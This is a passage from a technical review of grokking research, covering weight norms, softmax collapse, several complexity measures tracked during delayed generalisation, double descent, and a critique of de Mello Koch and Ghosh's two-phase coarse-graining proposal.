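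In the experiment, the true matrix was 20 × 20 with rank 3, and the model saw half of its entries. The model fitted these entries by time 1, but its matrix had many large singular values. From about time 100, all but three of them decayed towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix.

The link between a smaller norm and a simpler function depends on the model and on having enough data. Training reduced the two-weight network's norm without simplifying its function. None of these proofs shows that a smaller norm gives a transformer a lower effective rank, a shorter description or tighter clusters. Researchers infer such changes from experiments.

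### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' original network grokked without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' networks did too, even under plain gradient descent. One of them, a two-layer network, learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the addition table, and its weight norm rose during training.

Kumar and colleagues' squaring task is regression, so their result seems to conflict with Boursier and colleagues, who write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The likely explanation is that Kumar and colleagues' networks had reached a low training loss but not zero. The remaining error still produced gradients, which slowly changed the features. On this reading, the late phase is the slow end of fitting, not a drift along the zero-loss set. Noise can also cause drift without weight decay, as in a case Lyu and colleagues discuss where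 random errors are added to the labels.

Cross-entropy, by contrast, never reaches zero at finite weights. Even without weight decay, gradient flow moves many networks towards the same large-margin conditions that Lyu and colleagues derived with weight decay. The weight norm can keep growing throughout because the margin is measured relative to it. This process can be extremely slow. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment on modular addition, test accuracy rose from near zero to 100% between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. They could simulate such times only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell.

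In practice, rounding errors can stop the process much sooner. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a network adding modulo 113 gives the right answer a logit 5 higher than each of the 112 wrong ones. Doubling every logit reduces its loss from about 0.56 to 0.005 without changing any answers, so training keeps scaling the logits up.

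When the right answer's lead reaches 25, the exponentials of the wrong answers' scores add up to less than two billionths of the right answer's. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are both zero. Learning stalls once this happens on many examples.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the training set was large enough for generalisation to begin, test accuracy stopped improving as the collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. With 40% of the addition table used for training, the collapse came before any progress on the test data, and 64-bit arithmetic was not enough to produce grokking. Deliberately setting the gradients for the right answers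 to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way, which supports the idea that the missing gradients help cause the failure to generalise.

They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this change, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm. The result is weaker evidence about the role of rounding errors, because the new function also changes the loss and leaves larger errors for the network to correct.

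After the networks had fitted their data, their updates pointed largely along the existing weights, especially in the last layer, and so mostly scaled up the logits. In a second intervention, Prieto and colleagues removed this part of the gradient, keeping only the part perpendicular to the weights. The networks then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long delay after fitting. On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts this scaling, which allows the rest of the gradient to improve the solution.

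Squared error does not reward scaling up the logits, because it penalises logits that are too large. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without regularisation. In the same settings, however, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise.

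## Measuring how complex a network is while it groks

Some networks grok while their weight norm rises, so the norm cannot be a quantity that always falls during grokking. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers proposed several other measures of complexity and tracked them through the long delay before test accuracy rises. De Mello Koch and Ghosh later drew on such measures for a single two-phase account.

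### The linear mapping number

Counting linear regions works as a complexity measure for ReLU networks, but networks with smooth activation functions have no distinct linear regions to count. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) proposed the linear mapping number, a substitute that works for both kinds of network.

To compare two inputs, they move from one to the other in a straight line, stop at 21 evenly spaced points and record the network's outputs. If one linear function covers the whole path, every output changes at a constant rate. They therefore fit a straight line to each output and average the quality of the fits:

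$$L_{ij}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}r^2\big(y_k(t),\,t\big).$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at input $i$ to 1 at input $j$, and $y_k$ is the $k$-th of the $d$ outputs. $r^2$ is the share of the variation in $y_k$ that the straight line accounts for. The similarity $L_{ij}$ is 1 if every output follows a straight line and 0 if every output follows a symmetric parabola. Each input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

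The similarities among $N$ inputs form a matrix with eigenvalues $\mu_i$. If the inputs fall into separate groups that each share a linear function, every group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its size, and the other eigenvalues are zero. Liu and colleagues turn the eigenvalues into shares and calculate their entropy in bits:

$$\tilde\mu_i=\frac{|\mu_i|}{\sum_j|\mu_j|},\qquad S=-\sum_i\tilde\mu_i\log_2\tilde\mu_i,\qquad \mathrm{LMN}=2^{S}.$$

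With eight inputs, the number can lie anywhere between 1 and 8:

| Similarities among eight inputs | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Linear mapping number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 between all pairs | Eight of 1 | 3 bits | 8 |
| 0.5 between all pairs | One of 4.5, seven of 0.5 | 2.22 bits | 4.65 |
| 1 within two groups of four, 0 between them | Two of 4, six of 0 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 1 between all pairs | One of 8, seven of 0 | 0 bits | 1 |

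This is the formula for effective rank, applied to similarities between inputs instead of to a weight matrix. A deep network without nonlinear functions always scores 1, however large its weights are.

Liu and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 31, on combining rearrangements of four objects, and on XOR, which compares two five-digit binary strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. They trained each network on 80% of the task's table, using weight decay. The addition network was almost linear at the start, had memorised its training data by step 200 and had generalised by step 7,600. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when the network reached 100% training accuracy until it reached 100% test accuracy. The test loss fell roughly in proportion to this number, but had a more complicated relation to the weight norm.

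These figures describe the part of the network from the first hidden layer to the output. When Liu and colleagues started from the embeddings or the second hidden layer instead, the number levelled off soon after memorisation. They argue that the embeddings come too early in the calculation to be informative and that the second hidden layer is too close to the output. This explanation is plausible, but a researcher with a new network would not know in advance which layer to start from.

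On XOR, the number rose again after the network had generalised, from 15 to 20, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct methods. One treats the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same case, which gives three cases per digit and 15 in all. The other keeps all four pairs separate, which gives 20. They did not examine the network's internals to check this. If they are right, a network can become more complex without generalising any worse.

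The paper attributes grokking to compression, but its evidence is that two quantities fell together. It includes no networks that memorised and never generalised.

### Linear regions near the training data

Humayun and colleagues measure complexity around individual data points. The boundaries between linear regions lie where neurons switch on or off. The researchers place a small frame of 50 points around an image by stepping 0.005 forwards and backwards along 25 random perpendicular directions. If a neuron is on at some of these points and off at others, its boundary cuts the frame. Suppose a neuron switches on when a certain pixel exceeds 0.5, and the frame extends 0.005 on either side of that pixel's value. The boundary counts if the value is 0.497, but not if it is 0.48.

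They count the cuts in the first layer, pass the 50 points to the next layer, and count again. The sum over all layers is the network's local complexity at that image. The count is approximate because later layers distort the frame, but for a digit classifier it followed much the same curve as an exact count of regions.

Averaged over the training images, local complexity often falls briefly at the start of training. It then rises, generally until the network fits its training data, and falls again much later. The late fall also occurs at random points in the input space. To find out where the region boundaries went, Humayun and colleagues drew exact maps of flat slices through the input space of digit classifiers. The region boundaries had gathered along the decision boundary, a movement the researchers call region migration. In one network that grokked, two patches along the decision boundary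 contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, while two patches of the same area farther away contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

The movement coincided with a gain in adversarial robustness, the ability to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly to cause mistakes. A ResNet18, a standard image classifier, learned to recognise small colour photographs early in training, but its accuracy on altered photographs began to rise only after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, that accuracy almost matched its ordinary test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues saw the same delay in other image classifiers and in a small text model, in most cases without weight decay.

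They call this a form of grokking, and they claim in their title that deep networks always grok. Most of these classifiers did not grok under Power and colleagues' original definition, because their accuracy on ordinary test images rose early. Region migration did accompany delayed generalisation in a transformer learning modular addition and in a digit classifier that started with weights eight times the normal size. The digit example is disputed. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied the original *Omnigrok* version of this set-up and concluded that the unusual training recipe had damaged the network's representations early, which made its later recovery look like grokking.

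Humayun and colleagues report that the late fall in local complexity always began before the delayed improvement, and they argue that it causes the improvement. Some of their own experiments complicate this:

- **Random labels.** Networks that memorised randomly labelled digits also went through region migration, although later when they had more labels to memorise. Region migration can therefore occur even when there is no rule to learn.
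- **Weight decay.** Strong weight decay delayed region migration or removed it. In modular arithmetic, more weight decay usually makes grokking come sooner, up to a point.
- **Batch size.** Larger batches, which make the gradients less noisy, brought the gain in robustness forward. This counts against gradient noise as the driving force, though each step then also covers more images.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique, which recentres and rescales each neuron's input using the current batch, prevented the delayed gain in robustness or postponed it greatly. It also tends to pull the boundaries towards the training data, as the theory requires, but it changes training in other ways too.

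*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies trained networks in which a few activations are far larger than the rest. These large activations keep the representations away from the neurons' boundaries. In a small text transformer, setting the four largest to zero raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%. Setting four random activations to zero made little difference. However, setting the four largest to zero also reduced accuracy on unattacked inputs from 63% to 26%, so the lost robustness may partly reflect general damage.

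Local complexity is also mathematically connected to low rank. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a version of local complexity as the average density of boundaries near the data when random noise shifts each neuron's threshold slightly. The paper proves an upper bound on this density that depends on the ranks of the weight matrices, and shows that the density in turn limits how much the network's output varies across the data. These results give a reason for several measures to fall together. Low rank keeps the bound low, but a network with few boundaries near its data can still have high-rank weights.

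### The shortest description that preserves the loss

DeMoss and colleagues start from the minimum description length principle. The best model $M$ of some data $D$ minimises

$$C(M)+H(D\mid M),$$

where $C(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $H(D\mid M)$ is the number needed to correct its predictions. A lookup table only moves bits from the second term to the first.

Applying this to a network is difficult because trained weights contain a lot of random detail left over from their starting values and from training. An ordinary file compressor keeps that detail, and the compressed size of the raw weights hardly changed during training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore used rate-distortion theory, the theory of how short a description can be when some error is acceptable. A JPEG file, for example, leaves out details that people barely notice. For a network, the error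 is the change in training loss, which must stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The method coarsens the weights in two ways. The first is rounding. Rounding to the nearest 0.1, for example, turns 0.413, 0.396 and 0.802 into 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which are easier to compress. The second is discarding the smallest singular values of a matrix. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, but a version with only ten singular values takes 2,560 numbers to store. An automatic search tries different roundings and cut-offs, rejects any that change the loss too much, and keeps the smallest compressed file. This file is 30 to 40 times smaller than the compressed raw weights.

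Their main experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 1, which is a loose tolerance. If a network gives the right answers probabilities close to 1, the coarsened version may give them a typical probability of only 0.37. Other tolerances changed the height of the curves but not their shape.

The transformers learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. With regularisation, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Complexity generally stayed high in the unregularised networks, which never generalised. Seeing this pattern depends on how well the networks are compressed. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, they could no longer see the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in the networks with ordinary weight decay.

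They also propose a regulariser that adds 0.1 times the entropy of the weight matrices' normalised singular values to the loss. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so the penalty pushes the network towards low-rank weights. They combine it with weight decay and with random noise in the weights during training, which stops the network from relying on very precise weight values. These networks grokked and ended with lower effective ranks and shorter descriptions than networks trained with weight decay alone.

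This doesn't establish that the entropy penalty causes grokking, since weight decay alone also produced it. The shorter descriptions are also partly a result of the setup, because the regulariser encourages low rank and tolerance of small changes to the weights, and both properties shorten the measured description.

DeMoss and colleagues justify their measure with a theorem that relates complexity to generalisation. With probability $1-\delta$, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

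$$\sqrt{\frac{K+2\log K+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the complexity and $n$ the number of training examples. In their addition task, with about 2,550 training examples, the 17,000-bit lookup table gives a limit of about 1.8, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a difference below 10 percentage points, the description would have to be shorter than about 50 bits. None of the trained networks came close enough for the theorem to guarantee anything, so the link between their falling complexity and their better test accuracy remains empirical.

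### Synergy and redundancy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measure how neurons work together. For $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, they use a quantity called O-information:

$$\Omega=(n-2)H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\big],$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of all the variables together and $H(Z_{-j})$ the entropy of all except $Z_j$. Three copies of the same coin toss have an O-information of 1 bit. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, because the variables repeat the same information. Now take two separate coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. No single variable reveals anything about another, but any two determine the third. The O-information is −1 bit, and a negative value means that synergy dominates.

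Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information of every combination of clusters. The lowest value gave the network's synergy and the highest its redundancy. With weight decay of 0.1, they distinguished five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | No improvement yet |
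| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Loss has another small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | Accuracy still to rise |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

With weight decay of 2.0, the network went straight from emergence to decoupling and then entered a quiet final phase, making four phases in total. The number of phases therefore depends on the training settings. Clauw and colleagues interpret decoupling as compression, in which the network drops interactions it no longer needs. In the networks with less weight decay, synergy rises, falls and rises again before decoupling, so two phases would be too few to describe that part of training.

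They also suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking, but they compared only a handful of settings and call for more tests. In a preliminary causal test, they switched off all neurons outside the clusters with the highest synergy and trained the rest. With weight decay of 2.0, this smaller network grokked sooner than the original. But the neurons outside those clusters did not perform very differently when trained on their own, so the benefit may have little to do with synergy.

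### The curves turn at different times

Most of these measures rise before they fall. The rise is easy to explain, at least for the linear mapping number, because a network with small random weights is almost linear and needs a more complicated function to memorise its training data. The fall does not always follow. *Less is More* (2025) tracked the local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the representations spread in around each point, while transformers learned addition modulo 197. It rose in all the networks during the first few thousand steps, then fell in those that generalised and stayed mostly flat in those that saw only 10% or 15% of the addition table and did not generalise. Unlike the networks compared by DeMoss and colleagues, these all had the same weight decay, so a difference in regularisation cannot explain the result, though the difference in the amount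 of training data could.

The falls do not coincide:

| Measure | Timing of the fall |
|---|---|
| Linear mapping number | Between 100% training accuracy and 100% test accuracy |
| Local complexity | Begins before the delayed gain in accuracy or robustness |
| Description length | As test accuracy rises |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Begins at about the time test accuracy starts to rise |
| Effective rank of first-layer weights in the MLP of Mehendale and Chopra | Begins when test accuracy reaches 95% |
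| Effective rank of embeddings in the MLPs of *At-Grok Is Not Converged* | Settles at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy reaches 90% |

Some of this variation comes from the tasks and thresholds, but the design of the network also matters. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* compared transformers with and without layer normalisation, which rescales each representation to a standard spread. Networks without it had completed 87% of the fall in their embeddings' effective rank by the time they grokked, compared with 25% for networks with it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the comparison used few runs. In the same study, some networks reached about 99% test accuracy while the effective rank of their embeddings stayed near 42 for 200,000 steps. In networks trained with a slightly larger weight norm, the rank eventually fell to about 12. A network can therefore generalise almost perfectly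 without a large fall in this measure.

How a researcher analyzes a network can also change the apparent order of events. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) measured how many neurons agreed on the same frequency in networks learning multiplication modulo 97. Frequencies depend on the order in which the possible answers are listed, so Sivasankar compared different orders on the same activations. With the order that suits multiplication, agreement passed a set threshold an average of 1,745 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. With random orders, agreement passed that threshold in only some networks, about 1,030 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

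A measure that always changes before grokking may not show what causes it. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, memorisation came before grokking, and its average lead was longer than that of agreement between neurons. Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier claim that this agreement causes grokking.

A fall in complexity during the long delay before test accuracy rises could also be a sign that the network is already learning the rule. Chou and colleagues separated the final layer from the rest of the network and found that the representations improved gradually during this delay, while the final layer still favoured the training examples. The fall in complexity might reflect that improvement without contributing to it. Mehendale and Chopra later tested this possibility by changing the effective rank directly.

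## The 2025 proposal that grokking, double descent and compression are one process

De Mello Koch and Ghosh proposed in 2025 that the late fall in complexity belongs to a second phase of training shared by deep networks. On their account, this phase appears as delayed generalisation in grokking, as a loss of input information on the information plane, and as the second fall in test error in double descent.

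### Double descent over model size and over training time

Classical statistics predicts that as a model gains adjustable weights, test error falls because the model captures more of the pattern in the data, then rises because it also fits the noise. In double descent, the error falls a second time. As model size increases, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, then falls again in larger models.

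Linear regression shows why. Suppose a model with $d$ weights learns from $n$ noisy examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and takes the smallest weights that fit best. If the noise has variance 1, it adds on average

$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ for } d<n-1,\qquad \frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ for } d>n+1$$

to the squared test error. With 100 examples, that is about 1 for 50 weights, 10 for 90 and 98 for 98. It then drops to 11 for 110 weights, 1 for 200 and 0.1 for 1,000. Near the threshold, the model has almost no choice about how to fit the noise and needs huge weights to do it. A much larger model can fit the same noise with many small adjustments that nearly cancel out on new inputs.

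*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a similar explanation for neural networks. Beyond the threshold, the data determine each weight less strongly, and larger models fit equally well but can be more compressible. Random forests show the effect too, so it is not unique to deep learning.

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again during a single training run. Nakkiran and colleagues linked this to double descent over model size through effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. According to *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021), they hypothesised that this number increases with training time, so a long run can cross the interpolation threshold just as a growing model does. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the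 resulting prediction that raising effective complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise or lower test error when the two are close.

Effective model complexity measures how much the training procedure could fit, not how complicated its solution is. Under this hypothesis, effective model complexity is still rising during the second descent, so the hypothesis alone gives no reason to expect the network to become simpler.

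The standard demonstrations of double descent over training time also use wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks learned to classify small colour photographs, 20% of them mislabelled. Test error fell a second time only in networks wide enough to fit the data, and in the narrower ones it had not done so after 4,000 epochs. When Chou and colleagues removed the label noise from a similar experiment, the double descent disappeared.

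### Patterns learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already tried to explain both effects together. They treat a network as a collection of patterns, each of which correctly classifies a growing share of the training examples:

$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share the pattern can reach, $\alpha_i$ is its learning speed and $b_i$ is the time at which it reaches half that share. Each pattern also has a fixed score for how well it generalises. Davies and colleagues use three patterns: a heuristic that the network learns quickly and that generalises well, a slightly slower one that overfits, and a slow one that generalises well.

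The same equations can produce double descent or grokking, and changing only the values of $\gamma$ for the heuristic and the slow pattern turns one curve into the other. If the heuristic is useful, test accuracy rises early, falls as overfitting takes over and recovers when the model learns the slow pattern, which is double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the result is grokking.

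The model's most important step is an assumption, however. Suppose that late in training a memorising pattern and a perfect rule both classify every training example correctly. The model averages their generalisation scores of 0 and 1, which gives 50% test accuracy. To reach 100%, Davies and colleagues must assume that the network prefers the slow pattern. They attribute this preference to the network's inductive biases, but it does not follow from the equations.

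The experiments used transformers that learned division modulo 97. In one run, a plot of test accuracy showed ordinary grokking. On a logarithmic scale, the curve also had a small early bump, because the network first learned that zero divided by anything is zero. Such pairs make up only 1 in 97 of the table, so learning them raises accuracy from about 1% to 2%, which is hard to see on a linear scale. Accuracy on the other pairs then fell below chance as the network overfitted. The double descent was much more obvious in a plot of test loss.

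Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur as model size increased, and found that it did. They trained transformers with different embedding sizes for 400,000 steps each. As size increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the networks began to fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy improved only in networks considerably larger than needed to memorise the training set.

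This is good evidence that size and training time can play similar roles in modular division. Weight decay is harder to fit into the account. Davies and colleagues cite studies of double descent in which weight decay stops networks from learning slow features, whereas in grokking it helps them learn the slow solution sooner. They suggest that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation, but they did not test this.

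### Curve fitting followed by coarse-graining

In the version of *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics* published in *Physical Review E* in August 2025, de Mello Koch and Ghosh add compression of input information to the comparison. In their first phase, the network fits its training data and gathers information about the labels. In the second, much slower phase, it discards input details it does not need for its predictions. They call this coarse-graining, a physics term for replacing a detailed description with a rougher one.

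They reasoned that if grokking, double descent and compression are signs of one process, all three should start at the same time. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer for a million steps, using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, without weight decay. One task was modular division, with 40% of the table as training data. The other was multiplication in S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where multiplying means carrying out one rearrangement after another. Half of its 14,400 products served as training data.

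The preprint and the published article both give 96 as the modulus for division, but division is not properly defined for that modulus. Dividing by 2, for example, gives no answer for odd numbers and two answers for even numbers. The 96 may be a mistake for 97, the prime modulus that Power and colleagues used, which allows 96 possible divisors.

The published article also explains how the authors estimated mutual information, which the preprint did not. They sorted the activations into histogram bins, following Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, so the doubts about the 2017 measurements also apply here. The estimate can fall because activations cluster, even if different inputs still produce different activations.

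The reported turning points, in training steps, are:

| Event | Division | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error reaches about zero | About 5,000 | Well before 100,000 |
| Test accuracy starts to rise | Midway between 1,000 and 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Test loss starts its second fall | Midway between 1,000 and 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Input information peaks | Midway between 1,000 and 10,000 | About 100,000 |
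| Input information settles | About 100,000 | Past midway between 100,000 and 1,000,000 |

In the division task, test accuracy peaked at about the time the input information settled. In both tasks, the information changed direction at about the same step in the transformer's two layers.

### One independent clock

Two of the three signals in the table, test accuracy and test loss, are not separate, because they come from the same predictions on the same examples. The preprint labelled the third plot "test error", which would be the accuracy curve upside down. The published article corrects this to cross-entropy loss, which can rise while accuracy stays flat. With 120 possible answers, a network that gives each one equal probability has a loss of about 4.8. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, but its accuracy may be no worse.

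The test loss can therefore rise during memorisation because the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The loss falls again once the network gives more probability to the right answers. This also raises accuracy, so the loss should start to fall at about the same time as accuracy starts to rise. The double descent in these runs is largely grokking measured by loss, as in the plots of Davies and colleagues, and the experiment did not vary model size.

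That leaves mutual information as the only independent measure of when the phase changes. On the division task, the paper reports that fitting ends and generalisation starts at about the same time, so the turning point in mutual information could mark either. On the S5 task the two events are separate, and mutual information with the input peaks when generalisation starts, long after the network has fitted its data.

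This fits poorly with the hypothesis as stated, in which the second phase begins when training error reaches zero. In S5, the network started to compress only long after it had stopped making training errors. That timing fits better with compression that accompanies or results from generalisation than with compression that starts when fitting ends and eventually produces generalisation.

Other measurements suggest that a network's representations improve during the long wait before test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues trained networks on several grokking tasks, including S5, and measured how easily a linear function could separate the classes after a random projection of the representations to fewer dimensions. On test data, about 5% to 50% of the total improvement in separability came before test accuracy began to rise. De Mello Koch and Ghosh trained different networks, but the result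 makes it less likely that useful learning starts when input information peaks.

Chou and colleagues' work on double descent is also evidence against a single process. In their image classifier with noisy labels, the representations got worse while test accuracy fell. As accuracy recovered, the wrong labels increasingly dominated the updates to the final layer. In their grokking networks, by contrast, the representations improved throughout.

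In the published article, de Mello Koch and Ghosh are more cautious than in the preprint, and call their proposal speculative and not rigorously established. In a later talk on the work, de Mello Koch describes grokking, double descent and the information bottleneck as three distinct phenomena, to be used "as an independent probe of the same hidden learning dynamics". De Mello Koch also acknowledges that measured compression depends on the estimator, the activation function and noise, and treats the bottleneck as a diagnostic tool.

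Their best evidence is that the peaks in input information and test loss moved together. Both came after several thousand steps in division and after about 100,000 in S5. In the published article, they add that grokking came earlier with weight decay and the time scales still agreed, but they give no step counts for those runs. A peak at a fixed time after the start of training would not have moved in this way.

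However, a peak caused by generalisation would also have moved. Only an experiment that changes the compression itself could distinguish between these explanations, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh did not attempt one. They also did not report on networks that memorised without ever generalising. The talk proposes wider tests on language, vision and noisy labels, which would show how widely the agreement holds but not which change causes the other.

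### Three ways for a linear region to vanish

De Mello Koch and Ghosh also propose a geometric account of the second phase. As training changes the weights of a ReLU network, the boundaries between its linear regions move, and regions can vanish in three ways.

In a square of inputs with both coordinates between 0 and 1, one neuron might switch on when $x$ exceeds 0.5 and another when $y$ exceeds 0.5. Their boundaries would cross and divide the square into four regions.

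- **Alignment.** The second boundary rotates until it is the vertical line $x=0.7$. The lines no longer cross, and three regions remain.
- **Disappearance.** The second boundary then moves to $x=1.2$, outside the square. The neuron is now off for every input, and two regions remain.
- **Merging.** If the second boundary moves from $x=0.7$ to $x=0.5$ instead, it coincides with the first. Two regions remain, and crossing the line between them switches both neurons at once.

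Merging would help explain the dense bundles of boundaries that Humayun and colleagues found between classes. But all three movements can also happen in reverse and create regions. The picture describes how the number of regions could fall but doesn't explain why training would reduce it.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh did not observe these movements in their transformers. Those networks used GeLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU with no sharp switching point, and the experiments measured neither local complexity nor the linear mapping number. The link between vanishing regions and falling input information is therefore still a conjecture.

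### What renormalisation would require

The term coarse-graining is part of an analogy to the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to work out how a material behaves at large scales from the interactions of its smallest parts. The standard example is a magnet, modelled as a grid of tiny magnets called spins that each point up or down. Block-spin averaging replaces every two-by-two block with one spin representing its average, so a 32-by-32 grid shrinks to 16 by 16, then 8 by 8. After each step, physicists work out how strongly the new spins must interact to reproduce the behaviour of the old ones at large distances.

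Repeating the step changes the parameters that describe these interactions. Most shrink towards zero, and physicists call these irrelevant. If one halves at every step, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten. A few parameters, called relevant, grow, and marginal ones stay about the same. Materials that differ in their microscopic details can therefore behave identically at large scales, which is called universality. De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that a network in its second phase may similarly lose the details of its training examples and keep the few features that matter for prediction.

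To turn this into a theory, someone would have to define which parts of a network are neighbours, because averaging makes sense only for parts that belong together. They would also need a rule for combining those parts. *Logical Reasoning for Revealing the Critical Temperature through Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the renormalisation group applies the same transformation at every step, whereas training optimises each layer of a network separately. The theory should also identify quantities that shrink or grow at predictable rates, and use those rates to predict something researchers can measure independently.

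Robert de Mello Koch had already studied a related question, whether successive layers perform renormalisation. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) trained simple networks on simulated magnets. Many hidden neurons responded to small patches of neighbouring spins, much as block averages do. Patterns that the networks generated matched the magnet's large-scale statistics but not its finer ones. The authors warned that what counts as a neighbour may be unclear with other kinds of data.

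They also found a gap in Mehta and Schwab's 2014 argument that deep learning maps exactly onto renormalisation. The equations in that argument also hold for a model whose hidden neurons are statistically independent of its inputs, and such a model does no coarse-graining. Similar equations, or two curves that both fall, are therefore not enough to show that two processes are the same.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in 30 small two-layer networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. They treated the squared weight norm of each neuron as a spin. They defined the interaction between two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to their squared norms, which is large when both their activations and their output weights overlap. They then arranged the neurons in a line, with strongly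 interacting ones close together, and merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks.

They tracked the average interaction between nearest neighbours and between second-nearest neighbours through this merging. They used the changes to calculate five critical exponents, numbers that describe how a system behaves near an abrupt transition. These were within 1% to 10% of values measured directly from training runs.

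This agreement goes beyond analogy, but it has limits. The nearest neurons interacted only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest, so the neighbourhoods are weak. The direct measurements used different ranges of epochs for different exponents, and the choice of ranges could have affected the agreement. The result also gives little support to the idea of forgetting. In the two directions Chen and colleagues could measure, differences grew by factors of 1.57 and 1.62 per merging step. They would have had to track more quantities to find irrelevant ones, in which differences shrink.

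They also do the merging in a calculation on the network as it stands at a given epoch, but De Mello Koch and Ghosh need training itself to coarse-grain the network over time. In Chen and colleagues' theory, training time plays the role of temperature, not repeated averaging.

If grokking and double descent were the same kind of transition in the physicists' sense, they should share critical exponents. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) places them in different classes because double descent in a linear model has a different exponent from grokking. This is only weak evidence against a common process in transformers, since a linear model leaves out most of what happens in them.

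### Does training neglect the second phase?

De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that the long delay arises because standard training minimises the loss and compression is only a side effect. Rewarding compression directly might make networks generalise much sooner. The talk's proposals are to penalise input information while preserving label information, to penalise the linear mapping number, or to switch to a new objective once the network has fitted its data.

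After training error reaches zero, reducing the remaining cross-entropy loss can keep improving the solution, even without weight decay. The 2025 proposal's claim that zero training error means the loss has been fully minimised is therefore wrong, although its training objective contained no term for mutual information or linear regions. The proposal's finding that weight decay makes grokking happen earlier fits the idea that extra pressure shortens the second phase, but weight decay acts on the norm and may affect compression only indirectly.

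Truong and colleagues tested the role of the norm, which ordinary training already controls, by holding it at fixed values throughout training. Their networks grokked at every value, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm and varied about 19-fold over the range tested.

A delay can also have causes other than a missing objective. Prieto and colleagues almost eliminated the delay in grokking by removing the part of the gradient that only scaled up the weights, without rewarding any form of simplicity. For double descent, Davies and colleagues cite Heckel and Yilmaz, who removed the second descent by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that the layers learned at matching speeds. In the first case the updates were going in an unhelpful direction, and in the second part of the network was learning too slowly.

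Rewarding compression could even do harm, as compression did in the 2017 networks trained on 5% of the patterns. Requiring the network to preserve label information on the training set would not prevent this, because a network that memorises the training set already preserves all of it. If the penalty is on binned mutual information and the bins are fixed, a network could also reduce the penalty by rescaling its layers, without changing its answers.

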